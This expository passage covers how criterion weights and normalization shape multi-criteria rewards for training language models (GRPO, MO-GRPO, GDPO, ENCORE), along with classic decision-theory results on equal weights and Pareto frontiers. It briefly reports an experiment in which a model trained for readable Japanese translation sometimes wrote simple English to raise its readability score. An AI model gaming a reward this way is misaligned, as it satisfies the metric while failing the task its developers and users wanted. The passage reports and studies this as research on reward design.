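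The general formula gives the same comparison without this restriction. Weights spread evenly from .25 to .75 have a c² of 1/12, so with uncorrelated criteria ρ² is 12/13, or .92, about the same as 75 divided by 81. Since only the proportions between the weights affect ρ, the result also holds for ten coefficients between .1 and .3. The theorem's conclusion therefore extends to more predictors, as long as no weight is more than three times as large as another. Wainer called the range "no real restriction", but the small loss from equal weights depends largely on it. If five uncorrelated predictors have coefficients of .8, .1, .1, .1 and .1, the correct weights explain 68% of the variance and equal weights explain 29%.

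Pijl and Nijsse tried the method on data about pupils in the last two years of Dutch primary school. They used two or three predictors at a time, such as test scores, age and father's occupation, to predict which type of secondary school the pupils would reach without repeating a year. Equal weights usually lost little accuracy, but in two of the regressions they lost more than 6% of the variance, which is the corrected average loss for three predictors. This may be because the true coefficients were not spread as the theorem assumes.

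They also tested a gentler simplification, rounding the regression weights. Rounding to two decimals did almost no harm, but rounding to one decimal often did a lot, because a weight just under .05 became zero and its predictor dropped out of the formula. A predictor with such a small weight on a raw scale can still be important if its values vary widely. Rounding a weight of .043 to .04 therefore hardly affects the scores, but rounding it to 0 may. This fits with Rozeboom's advice that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort", as long as the digits are counted from the first nonzero one.

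### Criteria that come in groups

So far every pair of criteria has had the same correlation. In practice, a rubric might have four criteria about helpfulness and four about safety. Suppose criteria in the same group correlate .6 and criteria in different groups don't correlate at all. The average correlation over all pairs is .26. If four of the eight criteria get a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, putting this average into the formula suggests that the weighted score correlates .97 with the equally weighted score.

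The true figure depends on which criteria get the larger weights. If two of them are helpfulness criteria and two are safety criteria, it is .98, because the criteria with large weights measure much the same thing as those with small ones, and shifting weight between them changes little. If the developer gives all four helpfulness criteria a weight of 3 and all four safety criteria a weight of 1, it is .89. The weights then change the balance between two separate qualities, and the sums behave as if there were only two criteria.

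Rozeboom worked out how far such patterns can matter. Using the average correlation in the formula gives about the result to expect if the weights have nothing to do with the grouping. For the worst case, one needs the variances of the first two principal components. The first component is the direction in which the scores vary most, and the second is the direction in which they vary most among those uncorrelated with the first. If all the criteria point the same way, the lowest value is approximately

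ρ² = 1 / (1 + c² × second variance / first variance)

In the example with eight criteria, the two variances are equal and c² is 0.25, so ρ² is .80 and ρ is .89, as in the arrangement that favors helpfulness. If one quality dominates all the criteria, the ratio is small and even the worst choice of weights has little effect. Rozeboom thought ratios of .5 or more could well occur even in large sets of items that measure several things.

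The average correlation can be positive even when two groups of criteria conflict. Suppose each helpfulness criterion correlates −.35 with each safety criterion, while criteria in the same group still correlate .6. The average over all pairs is then slightly above zero, but tripling the weights on helpfulness lowers the combined score's correlation with the equally weighted score to .76. To find out whether their weights matter, developers should therefore compute this correlation from the full covariance matrix, using the weights they are considering.

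Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, the correlation between criteria that matters is the one among those answers, and the correlation across a whole data set can mislead. Suppose that question difficulty accounts for half of the variance in each of two criteria and raises or lowers both scores together. Within each question, answers that do better on one criterion tend to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −.4. Pooling all the answers gives a correlation of +.3. Combined scores with weights of 3 and 1 then correlate at .94 with equally weighted scores in the pooled data, but at .79 among answers to the same question.

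### Why close answers can still change places

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (Ree, Carretta and Earles, 1998) uses Wilks's result to argue that the weights don't matter when an organization accepts candidates from the highest score down, because the rank order stays almost constant. A correlation near 1 means that few pairs change order, but those few are spread unevenly through the ranking.

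If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that two sums with correlation ρ put in opposite orders is arccos(ρ)/π, with the angle in radians. For ρ = .97, this is about 8%, so in a group of 16 answers, which has 120 pairs, nine or ten pairs would typically change order. Pairs whose plain sums are further apart are less likely to change order. The other weights reverse 39% of pairs whose plain sums differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, 8% of those that differ by half a standard deviation, and 0.2% of those that differ by a full standard deviation.

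Two sets of weights can therefore give highly correlated scores and still often disagree about which of two good answers is better. These disagreements usually make little difference. Suppose equally weighted sums correlate .97 with correctly weighted ones. Using equal weights to pick the better of two random answers then gives 97% of the improvement over picking at random that the correct weights would give. That figure is for random pairs, however. A search for the best of many answers ends in a comparison between close competitors, and among those the criteria are also more likely to be negatively correlated than in the full set.

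## Stated weight and actual influence

The similarity between two weighted sums depends on the weights and on how much each criterion varies. If a developer gives two criteria the same weight, the one that varies more may therefore determine almost every comparison.

Statisticians know this problem from composite indices, which combine several statistics into one score for a country or a university. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied six of them, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the published weights hardly ever matched the influence of the variables. They begin with an invented dean who rates professors by the plain average of scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. If the scores are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications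 account for 7/9 of the variance in the ratings, or 78%. (The article puts the other two at 1.6% each, but the correct figure is 1/9, or 11%.)

The weights set an exchange rate between criteria. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, one extra point of accuracy makes up for losing two points of clarity, however the scores vary. But if every answer is about equally accurate, there is seldom a difference in accuracy to trade against clarity.

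### A criterion's share of the variance

One way to measure influence is to divide the variance of the weighted sum among the criteria:

share of criterion i = wᵢ(Sw)ᵢ / w′Sw

The denominator is the variance of the weighted sum, given by the covariance formula in the previous section, and (Sw)ᵢ is the covariance between criterion i and the weighted sum. The shares add up to 1. Paruolo and colleagues trace the measure to the psychologists Stanley and Wang, who introduced it in 1968 as the "effective weight".

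In the opening example of five answers scored on accuracy and clarity, accuracy has a variance of 200, clarity has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 16. With equal weights on the raw scores, accuracy's share of the combined score's variance is (200 + 16)/234, or 92%, and clarity's is 8%.

Putting every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make their influence match their weights. Suppose a reward is the sum of a safety check that 98% of answers pass and a style check that 50% pass, equally weighted and uncorrelated. A pass-or-fail score with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for safety and 0.25 for style. Style therefore accounts for about 93% of the reward's variance (0.25/0.2696), and safety for 7%. An uncorrelated criterion's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its weight, so safety would need about 3.6 times style's weight to match it.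 If 99.9% of answers passed the safety check, it would need about 16 times style's weight.

The safety check can still work when its share is small. An unsafe answer loses a full point, the same as an answer with poor style. The share is small because unsafe answers are rare, and a developer may be satisfied with that. The equal penalties may be the more serious problem, because an unsafe answer in good style ties with a safe answer in poor style.

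If every sampled answer passes the safety check, the safety score has zero variance and therefore no influence, whatever its weight. This can happen often in training, because each answer is compared with only a few others to the same question. If each answer independently has a 98% chance of passing, all 16 answers in a group pass 72% of the time. Real failures probably cluster on certain questions, which would leave even more groups with no failures.

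The shares also change as the model learns. Once 98% of answers pass the style check too, the two criteria have equal shares, even though the weights haven't changed. Some developers adjust the weights during training partly for this reason.

A share can be negative. If two standardized criteria correlate −.5 and have weights of 3 and 1, their shares are 107% and −7%. Answers with a higher weighted sum then tend to score lower on the second criterion, despite its positive weight. Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that cannot be negative. It is how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if one variable were held constant. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation between the variable and the index. For someone training a model, though, a negative share is useful because it shows that the reward may push a criterion in the wrong direction.

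### Overlapping criteria

Standardizing gives all criteria the same variance, but criteria that overlap can still have more influence than others. Suppose a rubric asks whether an answer cites evidence, whether it names its sources and whether it supports its claims, and each answer gets the same score on all three. They then act as one criterion with triple weight. If a fourth, uncorrelated criterion asks about tone, and all four are standardized and equally weighted, the three that overlap account for 90% of the variance in the total score. If they correlate .8 with each other, they still account for 89%.

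The dean has this problem after standardizing the scores. If teaching and administration correlate .7 and neither correlates with publications, publications account for 23% of the variance in the ratings, and teaching and administration account for 39% each. Measured by squared correlation with the ratings, teaching is almost three times as important as publications. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a professor complaining that research has become dispensable.

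Changing the weights cannot always fix this. In most of the indices they studied, no set of positive weights would have given the variables the importance that the developers stated. If two variables correlate at .9, an index made up only of the first still has a squared correlation of .81 with the second, so by this measure the second can never seem much less important than the first. The difficulty depends partly on the measure, because the second variable contributes none of that index's variance.

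Rubrics written by language models often contain overlapping criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). A language model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, which helps avoid criteria that nearly every answer passes. Filters then remove criteria that duplicate others or that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's.

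The last step sets the weights. In theory, the best weights depend on how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones, but estimating that requires human judgments. The method, which later comparisons call RRD-WU (for "whitened uniform"), therefore uses only the covariances between criteria, which can be estimated without human judgments. It converts the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance, weights these equally, and calculates the equivalent weights on the original criteria. Those weights are proportional to S^(−1/2) times a column of ones, where S is the covariance matrix of the original scores.

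In the dean's case, publications would keep a weight of 1 while teaching and administration would each get 0.77, and each of the three would account for a third of the variance. The correction is only partial when criteria are nearly identical. In the rubric with three overlapping criteria and one on tone, each of the three would get a weight of about 0.58, which lowers their combined share from 90% to 75%. Weights of 1/3 would be needed to lower it to 50%, so the filter that removes duplicates is still necessary.

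Shen and colleagues compared RRD-WU with equal weights and with weights chosen by a language model, using the same method to write the criteria in each case. Two of their four tests measure how often GPT-4o picks the better of two answers when it scores them with the rubric. The other two measure a trained model's overall score on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

| Test | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | RRD-WU |
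|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Human preferences, 10,200 pairs | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

The 3.3-point gap on JudgeBench amounts to only about 12 pairs, but the larger set of human preferences shows a similar advantage over equal weights. Judging answers with weights from a language model was more accurate than judging with equal weights, but training with the language model's weights produced slightly worse models, so a test on existing answers did not predict which of the two would train the better model. The choice of criteria mattered much more than the weights. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 42.9% with rubrics that the language model wrote without seeing any sample answers, compared with 55.6% with no rubric.

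Another result fits the explanation that overlap was the problem. When the researchers let the process add criteria for longer, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while RRD-WU stayed at about 73%.

### How GRPO normalizes the reward

GRPO, the training algorithm described at the start, standardizes rewards only after adding the criteria together. For each question, it computes the weighted sum for every answer in the group, subtracts the group's mean, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

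Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation leaves each criterion's share of the variance unchanged. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result for large groups: when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. The criterion that varies most therefore has the most influence.

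The alternative is to standardize each criterion within the group and then add. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, one fails the safety check and eight pass the style check, including the unsafe one. With equal weights, the two methods give these advantages:

| Answers | Safety | Style | Sum | Advantage, sum normalized | Advantage, each criterion normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
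| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

When GRPO normalizes the sum, it discourages the unsafe answer exactly as much as a safe one with poor style. Normalizing each criterion first discourages the unsafe answer more, because failing the safety criterion is so unusual in this group.

Separate normalization does not guarantee equal influence over the whole of training. If 72% of groups contain no unsafe answer, the safety check contributes nothing in those groups under either method. Its share over all groups with separate normalization would be about 22%, which is more than 7% but well short of half.

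Normalizing each criterion also changes what a weight means. In the table, failing the safety check lowers an answer's score by 4.1 points, and failing the style check lowers it by 2. If half the answers had been unsafe, failing either check would have lowered it by 2. The relative influence of safety and style therefore varies from question to question, even though the weights stay the same. And if the judge model marked the one answer unsafe by mistake, a good answer receives the large penalty.

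Normalizing the sum has its own drawback. If the answers to a question differ on only one criterion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that criterion's weight. A formatting check then affects the advantages as much with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 10. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. If a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail criteria, an answer gets the same advantage whether it is ahead by one point or two.

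### Experiments with separate normalization

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured translation quality, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. Under GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It sometimes raised readability by writing simple English instead of Japanese. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately and adds the results with equal weights. It raised readability to 0.69 and quality to 0.66. A judge model preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the untrained model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO.

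MO-GRPO in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation within the group. The comparison is therefore evidence that weights can matter a great deal when developers add together rewards that vary by different amounts. The researchers also tried computing each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and this prevented the problem nearly as well. They concluded that the rewards needed a reasonable scale, but not normalization within each group.

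Fixing the faulty reward also worked. When the same model translated into Chinese, its output was in the wrong language 69% of the time with GRPO and 6% with MO-GRPO. After the researchers added a large penalty for wrong-language output to the readability reward, the rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge model's preference for MO-GRPO over GRPO shrank to a few points.

Separate normalization can also keep training from making progress when the rewards conflict. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to favor long answers, and the other was for staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left Llama's scores on both almost unchanged, which the researchers consider the right outcome for two equally important rewards. The result resembles the earlier case of criteria with a strong negative correlation, where the plain sum hardly distinguishes between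 answers.

Ichihara and colleagues used only equal weights after normalization, so they did not test whether changing a weight has the intended effect. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this with their method, GDPO, which normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results, and then standardizes the total over the whole batch of questions. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length to see whether the model would write longer answers.

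The table gives the percentage of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. Before training, the percentage was 85.6%. In the last two columns, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
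| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight made almost no difference. Even at a quarter of the original weight, more than 95% of answers stayed within the limit. Average accuracy over five sets of problems changed by about one percentage point at most under either algorithm. Liu and colleagues explain that writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one, so the model learns to do it whatever the weight. A compatible explanation is that the length reward hardly varies once nearly all answers are short enough, so changing its weight has little effect.

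In this case, a developer who only wants short answers need not worry much about the weight, but lowering it will do little to let the model think for longer. Changing the definition of the reward had a much larger effect. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the share of long answers under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2% with no change in weight.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's behavior follows the weights more predictably under the new definition. The GRPO results clearly show this, since each reduction in weight led to more long answers. But for GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 added less than one percentage point. On AIME, GDPO was still more accurate than GRPO at every weight in the table, so its benefit does not seem to depend on careful weighting.

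Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a weighted version to train a model that answers questions by searching.

### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Doubling all the weights leaves the variance shares unchanged, but if the KL penalty is fixed, it has the same effect as halving β. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the algorithm normalizes.

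In standard GRPO, doubling all the weights doubles both the differences between the answers' rewards and the standard deviation that divides them, so the advantages stay the same. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty separately, after this step, so doubling the weights doesn't change the penalty's relative influence either. If the developer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, doubling the weights makes the penalty count for less.

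Dr. GRPO, a variant that Shen and colleagues used, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so doubling the weights doubles every advantage. With a separate penalty, tripling all the weights when β is 0.01 gives the same optimum as keeping the weights and lowering β to 0.0033. In GDPO, the final standardization over the batch cancels any factor common to all the weights. MO-GRPO has no such final step, so a common factor would remain if a developer applied weights after normalizing each reward.

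When a developer raises every weight and the model changes, the cause may be a weaker KL penalty relative to the reward rather than a new balance between the criteria. Dividing the weights by their total before comparing experiments avoids this confusion.

### When the most scattered scores are the least reliable

MO-GRPO and GDPO reduce the influence of criteria that vary a lot, whether or not the variation is informative. If the variation reflects real differences in quality, a developer may want to keep that influence. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how informative the variation is for safety rules such as avoiding discrimination. A language model rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on each of ten rules. The researchers then checked, for each rule, how often the answer that people had preferred received the higher rating.

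The paper uses entropy to measure how scattered a rule's ratings are. Entropy is zero if all the ratings are the same and highest if every possible rating is equally common. Rules with higher entropy tended to agree with people less often, with a correlation of −.93 between entropy and accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used 20 rules and a smaller rating model, the correlation was −.89.

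The ENCORE method makes each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy, so a rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets 39% less weight. On the safety questions of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between two answers, these weights raised accuracy from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. With another base model, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%, and even random weights reached 80.6%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with these reward models.

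The variance share may explain why equal weights did worse. Scattered ratings usually have a higher variance, so equal weights on raw ratings tend to give the least reliable rules the most influence. ENCORE reduces that influence. Standardizing the ratings might have some of the same effect, but the paper does not compare the two. They would not always give the same result, because ENCORE uses entropy and standardizing uses variance. For example, ratings split evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 0.69, while ratings spread evenly over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 have a lower variance, 0.10, but a higher entropy, 2.4.

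Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why weights fitted to human preferences would be close to zero for rules with the highest entropy. But the theorem assumes that such a rule does not rate better answers higher than worse ones, which does not follow from high entropy. If answers range evenly from very bad to very good, a perfect judge's ratings will also be evenly spread, and so have high entropy. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an empirical finding about these safety rules and rating models, and developers should check it before relying on it for other criteria.

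The method also fails for a rule that gives every answer the same rating. Those ratings have zero entropy, so ENCORE assigns the largest possible weight to the rule, although the rule can never rank one answer above another. Li and colleagues think a capable rating model would rarely produce constant ratings. But we should expect nearly constant ratings from a safety check that almost every answer passes.

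## Scoring every option and choosing one

In 1978 the psychologist Gary McClelland objected to the growing use of equal weights for decisions. He accepted the results on prediction but argued that they do not apply to choosing, because a prediction formula has to score every case well, while a decision-maker only needs to find the best option.

### The argument from the Pareto frontier

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A weighted sum with positive weights never puts a dominated option first, so the winner always comes from the options that nothing dominates, which are called the Pareto frontier. Of the five answers in the opening example, only D (accuracy 70, clarity 5) and E (accuracy 80, clarity 4) are on the frontier, so the other three can't win under any positive weights.

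Criteria that rise together across all the options conflict on the frontier. Accuracy and clarity have a correlation of .8 across the five answers, but −1 between D and E. With two criteria, any option on the frontier that is better on one is worse on the other, so the two always rank the frontier options in opposite orders. McClelland illustrates this with graduate admissions. A committee needs a formula to compare applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other, but not to prefer an applicant with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5.

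The ordinary correlation on the frontier can still lie anywhere between 0 and −1. To find typical values, McClelland studied frontiers of the form

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are an option's scores on two criteria, each between 0 and 1, and a sets how harsh the trade-off is. When a is 1 the frontier is a straight line, every gain costs an equal loss, and the correlation is −1. When a is 2 the frontier is a quarter circle and the correlation is −.93. When a is 8 the correlation is −.73, but the decision is easy because one option scores .92 on both criteria. McClelland therefore took −.7 to −1 as the usual range. The curves are invented, but in one real set of cars, quality and low cost correlated −.87 among the eight that no other car dominated.

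Equal weights work poorly when the criteria have a strong negative correlation, as the correlation formula showed. Suppose the decision-maker's true weights, which reflect how much each criterion matters to them, are .75 and .25. On the quarter circle, equal weights account for only 12% of the variance in the options' true values, while putting all the weight on the more important criterion accounts for 97%. By this measure, ignoring the less important criterion is better than weighting both equally whenever the larger true weight is above .58.

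The problem remains with more criteria. In McClelland's simulations with three to eight criteria, the average correlation on the frontier was close to the lowest possible value whatever the exponent. A Massachusetts school board had to choose among six ways of dividing a fixed budget between language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The average correlation was −.33, the lowest possible for four criteria. Since every plan spent the same total, weighting a dollar equally in each subject would have made all six plans tie.

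### What the wrong weights cost

The 12% figure measures how well equal weights rank the whole frontier, but McClelland argues that a decision-maker doesn't need to rank all of it. McClelland therefore also calculated the true value of the option chosen under each set of weights, as a share of the best value available.

On the quarter circle, the option with the highest weighted sum has scores in the same proportion as the weights. If the true weights are .75 and .25, the best option is (.95, .32), with a true value of .79. A decision-maker who uses equal weights selects (.71, .71), which has a true value of .71, or 89% of the best (90% with McClelland's rounded figures). One who reverses the weights selects (.32, .95) and gets 60% of the best value.

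Equal weights therefore do much better at choosing from this frontier than at ranking it. On a circular frontier, they keep 1/√(1 + c²) of the best value, where c² is again the variance of the true weights divided by their squared mean. The same formula holds for any number of criteria if the frontier is the matching part of a sphere. It also gives the correlation between equally and unequally weighted sums when the criteria are uncorrelated. Equal weights keep 90% of the best value when the true weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 65% when they are 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The correlation of −.93 makes the loss look worse than it is, although a loss of 35% is still large.

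These percentages also depend on what counts as zero. The worst option on the quarter circle is (0, 1), which is worth .25 under weights of .75 and .25. If we count that value as zero, equal weights keep 85% of the possible gain and reversed weights keep 41%.

### Choosing from a limited set

Dawes defended correlation as a measure of how well a formula supports choices. A graduate school with many places needs the best group of applicants, and a good ranking provides that. Correlation is also a suitable measure for choices between two random options, as Hogarth and Karelaia showed in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (2004) for normally distributed scores and outcomes. McClelland's objection applies more strongly when someone must pick a single option from a large set.

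Even then, the correlation in the full set affects how many options are on the frontier. In *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005) simulated choices from 21 options scored on six criteria. About seven options were on the frontier when every pair of criteria correlated .5, compared with about 20 when every pair correlated −.11.

They then tested what happens when a consumer looks at only some of the criteria, which gives the rest a weight of zero. With positive correlations, one or two criteria were enough to find an option within 10% of the best, measured on the range from the worst option to the best. This was true even when all six criteria were equally important. With negative correlations and equally important criteria, the consumer needed five of the six. If importance fell steeply, from a weight of .41 for the first criterion to .03 for the last, the most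 important criterion alone was enough.

McClelland called the positive correlation in admissions data "only apparent" because it disappears on the frontier, but the later simulations suggest that it still helps. An average correlation can be misleading here too. In a set modeled on real digital cameras, the correlations averaged zero, but some criteria conflicted sharply, and the results resembled those for negative correlations.

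### Similar value, different option

Suppose the options lie on the quarter circle, and a developer whose true weights are .75 and .25 uses .70 and .30 instead. The selected option moves from (.95, .32) to (.92, .39). Its score on the second criterion rises by 25%, and the true value falls by only 0.3%. As with answers D and E, users might notice a change that barely matters to the developer.

The true value changes so little because the developer started at the best point on the frontier. At a smooth maximum, the slope is zero. McClelland's proofs use this condition to locate the best option, by setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero:

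w₁ × (change in x₁) + w₂ × (change in x₂) = 0

At (.95, .32), raising the second criterion by .01 lowers the first by about .0033. The gain adds .25 × .01, or .0025, to the weighted score, and the drop subtracts .75 × .0033, about the same amount. The trade gets worse as the option moves further along the frontier, so the loss in weighted score grows roughly with the square of the distance. Doubling a small error in the weights therefore roughly doubles the movement and quadruples the loss.

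A more general argument works even when the frontier isn't smooth. Let A be the best option under the true weights w, and B the option that wins under the mistaken weights v. B scores at least as high as A under the mistaken weights, so A can be ahead under the true weights only because the two sets of weights differ. Therefore

value lost ≤ (w₁ − v₁)(A₁ − B₁) + (w₂ − v₂)(A₂ − B₂) + …

If each of two weights is off by .05 and scores run from 0 to 1, the loss cannot exceed .10, even if the choice moves from one end of the frontier to the other. In the example with weights of .70 and .30, the limit is about .005 and the actual loss is about .003. The limit assumes that the true value is a weighted sum of these criteria and that the decision-maker selects the option with the highest score.

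### Gentle, sharp and inward-bending frontiers

How far the choice moves depends on the shape of the frontier. The table uses McClelland's curves and true weights of .75 and .25. The last three columns give the share of the best value that a decision-maker keeps with each set of mistaken weights.

| Frontier | Best option | Equal weights | All weight on the first criterion | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
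| Gentle (a = 8) | (.97, .83) | 98% | 80% | 92% |
| Moderate (a = 2) | (.95, .32) | 89% | 95% | 60% |
| Sharp (a = 1.1) | (1.00, .00) | 71% | 100% | 33% |

A gentle frontier nearly forms a corner, where an option is good on both criteria. Most weights select an option near that corner, so the main mistake is ignoring one criterion completely. A sharp frontier is almost straight, so the best option is usually near one end, and equal weights select a compromise of little use to anyone with a clear priority.

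Small changes in the weights can also change the selected option a lot on the sharp frontier. Raising the first weight from .48 to .52 moves the selected option from (.33, .73) to (.73, .33). The first score more than doubles, but using the wrong one of these two weights loses only 3% of the value. On the quarter circle, the same change moves the selected option only from (.68, .73) to (.73, .68).

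If the frontier bends inward, a weighted sum selects only its ends. Consider three answers with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (.4, .4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced answer's weighted sum is always .4, while one of the others has a weighted sum of at least .5, so the balanced answer is never chosen. As the first weight passes .5, the choice switches from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

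On a graph, all options with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The option with the highest sum is the last one the line touches as it slides outward. If the frontier bulges outward, the right weights can select any option on it, but no weights can select an option inside a dent. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums therefore tend to find extreme solutions, and that they are risky to use when the shape of the frontier is unknown.

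The standard term for frontier options that no weights can select is "unsupported" (*ParetoChat*, 2026). According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), every option on the frontier is best for some choice of weights if the set of achievable scores, together with everything worse, is convex (has no dents). In many engineering problems the set is not convex, and changing the weights never reaches parts of the frontier.

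A developer whose priorities really are a weighted sum loses nothing by missing the balanced answer. But one who needs answers to be at least passable on both criteria might prefer (.4, .4) to either extreme, and no choice of weights will express that. The developer would have to change the formula, for example by scoring each answer by its lower score. The jump is a separate problem. The two extreme answers tie when the weights are equal, so a small error near that point costs little by the developer's own standards, even though it reverses what the answer is good at. (A policy that spreads its probability over many answers need not change so abruptly.)

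### Getting the order of importance right

McClelland also found that rough weights are often good enough if they put the criteria in the right order of importance. On the quarter circle, if the true weight on the first criterion is .25, any estimate between .1 and .4 leads to an option worth at least 95% as much as the best one. Accurate weights matter most on moderate frontiers like this one, where neither equal weights nor ignoring a criterion is safe. McClelland thought such frontiers were probably the most common.

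The simplest way to use the order is to apply rank weights, which are ⅔ and ⅓ for two criteria. If the order is right, these weights keep at least 95% of the best value on the gentle frontier, 89% on the moderate one and 94% on the sharp one, whatever the true weights are. The corresponding minimums for equal weights are 92%, 71% and 53%.

The guarantee is weaker with more criteria. Suppose the frontier is part of a sphere and the true weights are 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Choosing with rank weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 then gives 82% of the best possible value. This is still a substantial loss, though equal weights give only 65%. McClelland suggested that rank weights "may provide all the accuracy needed" for most decisions and left a formal evaluation to a later paper.

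Newman compared such weights on real data. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 criteria, with weights from 20 for fuel economy down to 3 for a small turning circle. The Volvo 164E scored highest under the club's weights, with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, which scored only 59 points under the club's weights. McClelland points out that using equal weights would therefore have lost 13% of the value. Rank weights also put the Volvo first, so using them would have lost nothing.

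Newman's results also show why agreement over the whole list is a poor guide to which option a method will choose. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items, was .77 between the club's ranking of the 24 cars and the equal-weights ranking, and .70 between the club's ranking and the rank-weights ranking. But rank weights found the club's best car and equal weights did not.

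However, the 13% loss depended on a near tie. Under equal weights the BMW scored 87 and the Volvo 86, so a slightly different measurement could have reversed their order and removed the loss. The Mercedes 300D, second by the club's weights, came third. A buyer who used equal weights to draw up a shortlist of three would have included the club's two best cars, and could then have thought harder about the weights.

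### The Denver police bullet

Dawes and McClelland drew opposite lessons from a decision about which bullet the Denver police should use. In 1974 the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one because they thought the old bullet too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to support their case.

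Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the policy question from the ballistics. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, which gave three criteria, namely stopping a person from returning fire, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Experts then rated 80 bullets on these criteria. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The City Council and the other parties accepted the resulting bullet, and the police began to use it.

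Dawes presents this as a success for choosing the right criteria and adding them up. The new bullet had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so it was better under any positive weights. Its improvement over the old bullet is not evidence that equal weights work better than other positive weights. The benefit came from scoring many bullets on separate criteria, which let the city find one both sides could accept. The case supports Dawes's claim that people are better at choosing what to measure than at combining the measurements in their heads.

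The choice among the best bullets did depend on the weights. Dawes notes that eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier and that any weighting rule would have selected one of them. McClelland found that a weighted sum could select only three, because the other five lay where the frontier curves inward. He used just two criteria, stopping power and avoiding injury, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three bullets scored (0, 1), (.28, .86) and (1, 0). The first wins if the weight on stopping power is below .33, the second if it is between .33 and .54, and the third if it is higher.

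Equal weights on these two criteria narrowly favor the middle bullet. Raising the weight on stopping power from .50 to .55 would switch the choice to the bullet with the most stopping power and the worst injuries. "Equal" is harder to interpret with the original three criteria, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were nearly identical. Weighting all three equally gives stopping power only about a third of the total weight, which is almost exactly the weight at which the first and second bullets tie.

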